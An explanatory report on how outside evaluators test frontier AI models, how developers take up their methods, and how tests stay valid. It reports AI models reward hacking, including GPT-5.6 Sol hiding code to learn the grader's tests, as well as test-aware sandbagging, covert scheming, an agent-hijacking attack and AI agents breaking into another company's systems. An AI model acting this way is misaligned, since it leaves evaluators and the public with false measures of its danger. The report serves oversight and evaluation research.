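# How AI developers absorb external evaluators' methods and how independent evaluation is sustained

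## Who evaluates AI systems from outside, and what they depend on

In third-party evaluation of AI, people from outside an AI company test its models or check how it handles safety. The companies that train and release models, usually called developers, also test their own products, but outsiders bring specialist knowledge and different ways of finding problems, and they have less reason to hope for a reassuring answer. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. Most of them can do their best work only with help from the company they are checking, and that company can learn to do much of the work itself.

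### The organizations

Small research groups, most of them nonprofits, do much of the best-known outside evaluation of AI systems. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in California, tests what models can do on their own, for instance how long a task they can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model would covertly work against its developer's intentions. SecureBio tests whether models know biology that could help someone build a weapon. Transluce studies model behavior and the quality of the tests, and Redwood Research works on the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

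Commercial firms also evaluate AI systems. Vals AI scores models on professional tasks in fields such as law and finance. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first outside team that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named to work inside its offices.

Government institutes also evaluate AI systems, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They can draw on national-security expertise that private groups lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI calls its agreements with both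 institutes voluntary, so in this case even a state body was testing at the company's invitation.

### What an evaluation produces

An evaluator typically gives a model a set of questions or scenarios and analyzes the responses. The result may be a score, a working attack like CAISI's, or a written judgment about a risk. Developers may respond by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, disclosing its bad behavior, or holding back a release. Work called "evaluation" varies considerably in what it requires and what it can establish.

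Testing a model is the narrowest of these jobs. To find out what a model can do, or how it behaves under pressure, evaluators need the model itself, preferably without its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups working on biology and hacking tested its models both with and without protections, and several could read the models' step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also asks subject experts to try their own realistic scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure such results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test.

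Outsiders who review a developer's claims examine evidence from tests the developer has already run, instead of running their own. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The worry was that a malicious user could train the model further until it became dangerous in biology or hacking. OpenAI ran that training itself, then spent several weeks showing outside reviewers its methods and results. It adopted some of the changes they recommended and gave reasons for rejecting the others. OpenAI justified using review over independent testing by arguing that few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such experiments. That is probably true, but it also means that the reviewers were judging work they could not redo.

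*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. An audit in this sense includes claim review but also examines how the company guards against theft, how its own staff use unreleased models, and who makes safety decisions and how. The scope is wider because a model that passes every test can still be stolen, or can do harm inside the company before anyone releases it.

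Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Audits at the other levels depend to some degree on the company's word, so a reader who sees "independently evaluated" in a launch announcement needs to know which level of assurance the evaluation reached.

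### From informal pilots to evaluators on the inside

In 2023, when METR was still a team within the Alignment Research Center, it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some observers thought these tests were audits. METR later asked people not to regard them as audits, and described them as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

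One reason was that METR worked under nondisclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Another was that nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect release decisions. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and it never saw the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better than the versions it had tested. OpenAI acknowledged these gaps in its launch documentation. METR added that it did not need to be an auditor. Its priority was the science of evaluation, and it hoped to produce procedures that a government, another outside group or a developer's own staff could use.

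Published results then lagged behind promises of early access. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pledged in 2023 to share models with the British government, and in August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a similar arrangement with the US institute that later became CAISI, as Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reported. METR's list of model evaluations has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024.

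After that, the entries come every few months. By the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI was coordinating outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. All of this testing remained voluntary. Of the 15 evaluations listed up to September 2026, METR carried out 12 in partnership with the developer. The three without company involvement all covered the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their makers had released for download. METR can test a closed model without permission once it is on sale, but it needs the developer to grant access before release.

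In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers disclosed incidents of their own. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reproduces the announcement in which he promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" so that they could verify safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a matching pledge. This arrangement is called embedded evaluation. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Faculty on September 18, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

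The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed minimum conditions for embedded evaluators in a public letter. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that the letter asked that these evaluators not be owned or governed by leading AI companies, have no other significant commercial business with them, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Anthropic's first choice fit poorly with the condition on other business, since Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to enterprises.

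On September 29 the idea acquired a presidential signature. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

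- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify who will choose the external auditors or what standards they will apply. The accord was still a political change. Officials had distrusted many of the likely evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism,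 a philanthropic movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI down, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the accord as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's pledge. That reading is generous, because an outside check on whether controls work is much less than a permanent team with an employee's access. In October Anthropic admitted six METR staff on terms fairly close to its pledge. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and cited its commitments under the accord. Several researchers told Boise State Public Radio, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers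 worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the access fell well short of what Altman had promised. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it plausible that OpenAI had met the accord while retreating from the pledge. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What developers take, and what evaluators need

A developer that works with outside evaluators learns from them, whatever the terms. Absorption is when a developer takes up an outside evaluator's methods, tests, findings or staff so that it can do the work itself. Much of this is welcome. The gpt-oss reviewers improved OpenAI's own experiment, and METR intended from the start to build procedures that a developer's staff could run. But absorption goes further than spreading good methods.

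A developer that knows an external evaluator's test in detail may train its models toward that test, intentionally or not, which would raise the score without reducing the danger. The developer may also decide that, having learned the method, it no longer needs the evaluator. The public would then be relying on the company's account of itself again, though one based on better tests. In the extreme case, the developer buys the evaluator. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

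Evaluators' needs can also give developers power over them. Independence is an evaluator's freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and report them without the developer's control or reward. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that this freedom means little unless the evaluator can run and repeat tests and belongs to an institution stable enough to keep doing so. The paper examines who designed each evaluation, and who controlled the computing power, funding and model access, in twelve African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by government institutes. Evaluators who had authority over the design but not over those resources were at most partly independent. Kenya's institute, for example, built new test tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise, but there is no record that it ran the models. The finding follows partly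 from the paper's definition of independence, since a group that cannot sustain its own testing already fails one of the conditions. It is still a useful reminder to check who controls the resources as well as whether anyone censored the report.

Evaluators of the leading models depend on developers for most of what Adan and colleagues list, including time and information. SecureBio agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four, but an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. Developers usually share non-public material under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. Financial support varies. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and makes no payment contingent on results, while METR declines pay but accepts free access to models and free use of them.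 As of late 2025, OpenAI also reviewed and approved what its assessors published, for confidentiality and accuracy.

Dependence of this kind can lead to capture, in which an evaluator drifts toward the interests or outlook of the firm it assesses, even if the firm makes no threat. Adan and colleagues draw on the scholar Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who rely on industry resources feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lead them to lose access later. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies". This disclosure is not evidence that METR has softened a finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to limit familiarity bias, a separate risk that comes from long contact with a firm.

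Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Events in October 2026 suggest that they have most of it. On October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' reports, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Ten days later, METR had terms that let Anthropic require narrow redactions but not veto its findings, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. SecureBio, which had a lower tier of access, still needed approval to publish. Anthropic said it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators new to it while they establish a working relationship. Under that policy, an evaluator gains freedom to publish by building a relationship with the company, but that relationship can also erode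 its independence.

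## How evaluation methods pass from outsiders to developers

In 1990 the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave the name "absorptive capacity" to a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm's employees already know about related subjects. A firm without chemists, for example, will get little out of a chemistry journal. A company's own research therefore not only produces inventions but also maintains a staff who can understand other people's inventions.

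Cohen and Levinthal drew their evidence from American manufacturing, so their idea applies to AI evaluation only by analogy. The analogy is useful because developers' knowledge varies widely across the work. They employ many of the people who best understand how to run AI models, and can copy a test of programming skill soon after it appears. They know less about virology, and less still about classified weapons research. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, considers outside assessment particularly helpful in specialized or classified fields where its members may lack data or expertise. If the analogy holds, developers will find it easiest to replace the evaluators whose skills most resemble their own.

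### Written methods and practical skill

Some of what evaluators know is written down in test code, tasks and scoring rules, which a developer can copy quickly. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't fully put into words. For example, experienced evaluators know how to bring out a model's best performance, called elicitation, and what to look for in a transcript, the record of what a model did during a test.

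OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two examples of how both skills can change a result considerably. In a hacking test by UK AISI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the largest budget. A less experienced team could run the same tasks with the smaller budget and underestimate the model's hacking ability. In METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model initially seemed able to complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the test instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

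Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, add that people may need to know in detail how a test was developed to interpret its results. Eliciting a model's abilities by hand can also take repeated work with that model. A developer doesn't gain this knowledge or experience by downloading a test.

### Shared software

In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, a toolkit for building repeatable tests of AI models, scoring the results and keeping detailed logs. It is open source, so anyone may use and change it for free. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests. Its maintainers say on the funding site Manifund that UK AISI, CAISI and METR use it, and that without it people would have to run many of these tests from researchers' unmaintained code.

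It is harder to say how much developers use Inspect. When UK AISI described the toolkit's spread in June 2026, it named METR and Apollo Research but no developer. It had earlier counted "frontier labs" among the contributors, also without naming them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the clearest case, an auditing tool of the same name that the company built on Inspect. Using Inspect let Anthropic connect the tool to most companies' models without writing the connecting software itself.

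Apollo Research's reasons for switching to Inspect explain why common software speeds up the transfer of methods. Apollo had its own framework and had found it painful to convert its tests to the frameworks its partners used. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a three-month trial, after which the group dropped its framework and hoped that others would adopt Inspect as the standard for sharing tests. The switch meant that Apollo would probably wait longer for new features and had to accept some design decisions it disagreed with. Using a shared framework also makes it easier for a developer to run an evaluator's tests without the evaluator.

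In June 2026, UK AISI published an *Engineering Playbook* on the infrastructure for running evaluations, such as safe places to run untrusted code and ways to host the largest downloadable models. The institute invites organizations to base their own evaluation platforms on it. Developers already have most of this infrastructure, so the playbook will probably help new evaluators more.

### Published tests in developers' own reports

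Developers also use tests from published research to judge their own models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives results on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems with complex laboratory procedures. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models on RE-Bench, but its total score stayed substantially below Google's alert threshold, which is meant to warn that a model is approaching a dangerous capability. It showed no statistically significant change on the virology test.

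METR and SecureBio supplied the tests here, while Google decided what score should cause alarm and what the results meant for release. Google also brought in outside testers, who used their own methods on a similar earlier version of the model, and it reports that their findings agreed with its own. That agreement gives Google's findings some support, but readers can't judge how much because Google doesn't name the testers.

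Anthropic has used METR's work in a similar way. Its own autonomy tests for the Claude 4 models include a METR task on removing duplicate data, according to the models' system card (the report a developer publishes with a model).

METR has kept more control over its time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can finish at a given success rate. METR estimates it using a shared set of tasks, one scoring method and a few standard setups. When METR added tasks and moved from its older software to Inspect, it announced the change and retested models. OpenAI cites the time horizon as an outside evaluation that supplements its own. A developer that copied the tasks would still need METR's judgment about which successes to exclude, and the GPT-5.4 case suggests that this judgment can halve the estimate.

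A developer can also turn a public measure into a private one. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) used an "internal fork" of the index, its own modified copy, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A day later it revised the card to keep readers from confusing the copy with Epoch's public leaderboard. Outsiders cannot recalculate the copy's scores because they drew partly on internal benchmarks.

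### Licensed tests and commissioned work

Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio licensed tests directly to several frontier developers in 2025. The group also measured how well human experts do on tests, checked the quality of evaluations and assessed whole models before release. It keeps several of its benchmarks private, which helps keep the questions out of training data and gives developers a reason to keep working with the group.

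Besides testing models, SecureBio gave developers datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics so that they could remove such material from the text their models learn from. According to Mueller and Donoughe, who run SecureBio and its AI team, this directly influenced the design of several frontier models. They don't name the models or give figures for how much the filtering reduced the danger. If SecureBio later tests one of those models, it will be testing a safeguard it helped build.

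The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "supplementation" for cases where outside specialists design tests for a developer's internal use or help when its own team is busy. The Forum sees this as an advantage because a developer can draw on specialists without keeping a large permanent staff for every possible risk. It may also limit how much developers absorb the specialists' methods. If a subject is far from a company's main business, paying for expertise could remain cheaper than learning it, and the evaluator would keep its customer.

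A contract can give the developer control over what an evaluator invents. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. Under these terms, an evaluator's work product is part of OpenAI's confidential information, but the evaluator can use it for noncommercial research, subject to OpenAI's usual approval before publication. So if an evaluator discovers a better technique while testing an unreleased model, OpenAI can learn it at once, but other evaluators may have to wait for OpenAI to approve publication.

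### Joint research and repairs

People pick up tacit skills most easily by working together. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published joint research on scheming, the covert behavior that Apollo specializes in detecting. OpenAI trained two of its models to avoid covert actions, and the researchers tested them in a wide range of scenarios. Covert actions became much rarer but did not disappear. The trained models were also more likely to recognize that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not have been real.

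That problem came up again when Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform to protect itself. In the tests, the model understood that high scores might lead the company to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. OpenAI let Apollo read the model's step-by-step reasoning, as it has done for Apollo and METR since GPT-5. GPT-5.5 answered correctly nearly every time, but in 52% of these cases its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo found no such signs in comparison cases without the threat. OpenAI now uses Apollo's result as an example of good reporting and wants every evaluator to describe how it checked for test awareness.

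In this case, Apollo gained evidence it could not have collected alone, and OpenAI gained a method and a reason for caution. The published accounts don't show how much OpenAI's staff learned about designing such tests themselves.

Government testers have passed on their findings by helping developers fix flaws. OpenAI took one business day to fix the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse lasted much longer, from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute's staff probed prototypes, and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its products, its enforcement of its rules and the training of its classifiers (models that detect forbidden content). OpenAI also kept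 a set of the institute's attacks as its own test of the improved safeguards.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. AISI and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, both endorsed OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of this work but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The evidence for the repairs is therefore good, but most of it comes from the companies that made them.

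A developer can fix a flaw quickly without learning how to find the next one. Because OpenAI's engineers knew the product well, they could understand the two flaws CAISI found and fix them within a day. Finding them had taken a team with experience in both ordinary cybersecurity and attacks on AI agents and, by OpenAI's account, some invention.

### Hiring and acquisition

Hiring an evaluator is probably the most complete way for a developer to absorb evaluation methods, because the person brings tacit skill, but the evidence for this kind of transfer is anecdotal. People do move between organizations in the field. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and JJ Allaire, who created Inspect at UK AISI, is a founder of the evaluation nonprofit Meridian Labs. Neither case involves a developer hiring from an evaluator, and even a list of such hires would not show whether the new employees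 changed how the company tests its models.

Acquisitions are better documented. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, a company whose software lets businesses attack their own AI applications to find weaknesses. Promptfoo had 23 people and, according to its founders, more than 350,000 developers as users. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents inside companies. TechInformed noted that neither side disclosed the price or a timetable for the integration.

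In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised that the software would remain open source and would continue to support models from many companies. The first promise has held so far. Promptfoo's code page now describes it as part of OpenAI, but the code is still available under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy and change it. OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide recommends the software to customers. If OpenAI stopped developing it, other programmers could continue from the existing code. But the license does not oblige OpenAI to keep improving the open version, or to make it work equally well with competitors' models.

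Much of the code was already free, so OpenAI was paying largely for the people, their experience with customers and control over what they build next. The purchase is therefore a good example of a developer buying tacit knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the loss of independent evaluators, because Promptfoo sold tools to businesses and was not known for evaluating OpenAI's most capable models. Buying Goodfire, which reportedly turned OpenAI down, would have been more worrying, since OpenAI later signed it up as an outside evaluator.

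### Methods that developers give to evaluators

Two months after OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal, Anthropic gave away Petri, an evaluation tool it had released in October 2025. Petri uses AI models to test other AI models. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI financial adviser learning that its instructions are about to change. An "auditor" model then plays the people and simulates the software that the tested model interacts with, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviors such as deceiving the user. Anthropic published 111 of these descriptions and tried them on 14 models.

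Petri is partly an attempt to write down tacit skill. Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions, invented obviously artificial situations or gave up after one refusal. Anthropic's researchers looked for such habits in the transcripts and repeatedly revised the auditor's instructions. Users get some of what those researchers learned, though Anthropic calls the auditor imperfect and advises users to check the judge's scores by reading transcripts themselves.

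Users also get some of Anthropic's opinions about good behavior. The company expects reasonable people to disagree with its definition of misaligned behavior and encourages them to write their own. Anthropic had five models from three companies take turns as auditor and judge, and found slight evidence that some judges favored models from their own family. It averaged the scores to reduce this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were roughly tied as the safest models on most measures. That result may well be right, but Anthropic, which makes Claude, chose the test situations.

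Outside evaluators adopted Anthropic's Petri. UK AISI used an early version on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make tests harder for models to recognize. In May 2026 Anthropic handed further development to Meridian Labs so that the industry would see Petri's results as neutral. Evaluators have more reason to trust Petri's assessments of Anthropic's models now that Anthropic no longer controls its development, but they still have to examine the scenarios Anthropic left in it.

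OpenAI's playbook, published the same month, offers advice about how to test. Much of it concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets it try again. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier material and kept the important parts. An evaluator whose harness lacks this feature will underrate the model. The right setup depends on what the evaluator wants to show:

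- To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably put together.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use a shared harness or a standard set of them.
- To test safeguards, they should attempt the strongest credible attack that fits a stated budget.

Evaluation reports should explain how evaluators checked for reward hacking, refusals, faulty tasks, sandbagging and answers that had leaked into training data. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants the report to describe that score as a lower limit on what the model can do.

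This advice is mostly good, and following it would tend to make OpenAI's models look more dangerous. A company that only wanted reassuring results would have little reason to ask for stronger tests. OpenAI also knows things about its models that would take outsiders weeks to work out, and it gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from the models.

Some of the advice suits OpenAI, however. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to include at least a baseline run with Codex, its own coding agent, which makes sense because many customers will use the models that way. But it also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a common harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. If the harness matters as much as OpenAI argues in the playbook, a competitor's model could do worse in software that OpenAI designed.

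The playbook also omits conditions that evaluators need to do this work, such as a minimum testing time and a right to publish. OpenAI considers it a measurement failure when evaluators could have drawn out more of a model's ability and did not. SecureBio had four days with Astra. An evaluator in that position could fall short of OpenAI's standard because of OpenAI's own schedule, which would give the company a respectable scientific reason to discount an unwelcome result. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used the playbook this way.

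OpenAI hopes the playbook will inform national and international standards. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes OpenAI's part in founding the Appia Foundation, which will turn broad standards into criteria that third parties can use to check AI companies and their products. OpenAI is therefore helping to write the criteria for outside assessment while also advising the assessors and controlling their access to its models.

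Keeping developers out of standard-setting would probably make the standards worse. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that private companies hold much of the necessary expertise and data but also have an interest in favorable results. They propose giving publicly accountable bodies a larger role when preventing a risk matters most and both companies and outside evaluators have competing incentives. Standards could be set in a similar way, with developers proposing methods and supplying evidence, and people who do not depend on them deciding what counts as a good assessment.

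### Gains and losses

The main benefit of developers absorbing outside evaluators' methods is that more testing happens, and earlier. Google checks candidate versions of its models at the end of training runs and uses the results to decide whether to run its fuller set of risk tests. An outside team could hardly keep up without permanent access. Good tests also spread across companies. By SecureBio's count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its benchmarks in their model reports or risk frameworks. A small nonprofit would struggle to test every version of those companies' models itself.

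The drawbacks are harder to document. One is that developers and evaluators may come to miss the same problems. Anthropic and UK AISI both used Petri on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Petri tends not to provoke some kind of misbehavior, both could miss it, and their agreement would look more reassuring than it should. UK AISI can reduce this risk by writing its own scenarios and using other methods as well. The risk is plausible, but it is still inferred from how tests work, and there is no known case in which developers and evaluators missed a serious problem because they shared a tool.

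Outside groups could also lose staff as developers absorb their methods. The Frontier Model Forum describes experts with both skill in elicitation and deep knowledge of a field as scarce. When one of them joins a developer, the company's testing may improve while the outside group that could have checked it gets weaker. It is unclear whether this has happened on a large scale, but at least one evaluator, SecureBio, tripled its AI team in 2025 while working closely with developers.

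There is better evidence for the loss of public methods. Anthropic's private version of the Epoch index is one example, and its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is another. The company's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests, so it based its judgment about automated research mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, as METR explained in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Those employees may be well placed to judge whether Claude could do a junior colleague's job. But outsiders would need Anthropic's permission to repeat the survey, which they don't need to rerun a published benchmark.

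## Keeping tests valid once developers know the method

A test result matters because of what it suggests about situations outside the test. SecureBio asks a model a few hundred questions about laboratory virology to estimate how much the model could help someone doing that work, even though that person would ask different questions. If the developer knows SecureBio's questions, or even the kind of question SecureBio asks, the score may stop being a good guide to how much the model could help. Evaluators still have to share some details, because developers use outside tests to check their own models and readers need some detail to judge a result.

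### How a known test loses its value

The best-known problem is contamination, in which test items end up in a model's training data. Developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, which can include a published benchmark or a forum post that quotes it. The model may then reproduce an answer from its training data that it could not have worked out. Contamination can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

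Publishing solutions can spoil a test even if they never enter the training data. CAISI staff searched their records of past tests with an AI tool, had people confirm the results, and found that some models had looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges online. NIST classes this as "solution contamination".

A developer can also train on tasks that resemble the test. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, warns that training on a benchmark's format may inflate scores, as training on its contents does. A company might do this to look good, or it might do so by accident if it buys practice problems from a supplier that imitated a popular benchmark. The effect is hard to judge because practice can also teach a real skill. A model that trains on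 laboratory troubleshooting may become better at it, in which case its higher score is correct. The score is misleading only to the extent that the increase comes from learning to handle one style of question.

Choosing between versions of a model by their test scores can also bias the reported score, even if nobody trained on the test or read its questions. Suppose a developer has ten versions that would each succeed on 60% of an endless supply of similar tasks. On a test of 40 tasks, luck typically moves a score about 8 points up or down. If each version's luck is independent, the best of the ten will score around 72% on average. A developer that releases this version and reports its score overstates the model's ability by about 12 points. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer hoping to stay below an alert threshold might instead choose the version with the lowest score, which would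 make the model look safer than it is.

Developers compare versions all the time, so this can easily happen by accident. SecureBio tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of GPT-5.5 before release, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* mentions access to several checkpoints of the later model. There is no sign that OpenAI used SecureBio's scores to choose among them.

Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. This matters most for tests of behavior, such as Apollo's tests for scheming. Apollo found that 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples included a suspicion that it was in an alignment test, against 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or its output may just mention suspicions less. Training meant to make a model safer can also lead it to recognize tests and behave differently, as OpenAI's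 training against covert actions seems to have done. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because a scenario the model has never seen can still look staged.

Some models also cheat during the test. When METR (2026) began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests used to mark its work. As with GPT-5.4, the time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the cheating. An evaluator therefore has to hide the answers from the model during the test as well as from the developer beforehand.

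A developer can cause each of these problems by accident, although it can also train on test questions deliberately. A promise not to cheat therefore helps but is not enough, and evaluators need precautions that catch honest mistakes as well as cheating.

### What to publish

One precaution is to limit what outsiders can read. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), makes openness the default but proposes "selective disclosure", meaning that evaluators should hold back details that could help an attacker or ruin the test. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the post as a case for maximum transparency, despite this exception.

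Publishing everything is best for replication, because anyone can rerun the test, check the scoring and look for faulty questions. Private tests can keep serious faults for a long time. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had announced more than a year and a half earlier. Outsiders had little chance of finding those errors because nearly all the problems were private. But a fully public test is the easiest to contaminate, and in some subjects publishing one would be dangerous, since a good test of weapons knowledge may contain detailed questions and correct answers about making weapons.

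An evaluator can instead publish the method and keep the test items private. The Canadian institute recommends explaining how a sensitive dataset was made and validated, perhaps with invented examples. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) takes this approach with VirBench, a benchmark for AI agents that work with viral genetic data. The code is public, but the researchers withhold the full dataset to keep it out of training data, and ask anyone who wants it to contact them. Other scientists can apply the method to their own questions and see whether they reach similar conclusions, but they can't check the original score unless the VirBench team gives them access to the dataset.

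Withholding test items reduces contamination and keeps dangerous answers from circulating, but it does much less to stop a developer from training on similar tasks. The Canadian institute points out that a developer can use any released part of a test to generate more questions like it. It concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of the items to reduce the risk substantially, though how large is still an open question.

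Keeping both the method and the test items private gives the most protection against misuse and training toward the test. This makes sense for working attacks on a model's safeguards, where the method is the dangerous part. The Canadian institute would have evaluators send such findings securely to the developer or to government institutes and give the public a general description. But nobody else can replicate the result, and a mistake in the method could survive for years. Developers would also learn little they could use in their own testing.

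The evaluator can give different groups different information. The Canadian institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need detailed findings to fix a model. Developers need these details most, but they could also use them to train toward the test. For most tests of dangerous abilities, the best compromise is probably to publish the method with a few harmless examples and keep most of the items private. Other experts can then criticize the design, where they are most likely to find a serious mistake.

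NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program makes this compromise easier. An outside expert supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data and publishes the scores with a measure of uncertainty. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes the agency as a neutral host for data whose owners can't or don't want to release it. According to NIST's *FAQs*, each task will have a published specification, so developers will know the method but not the test items.

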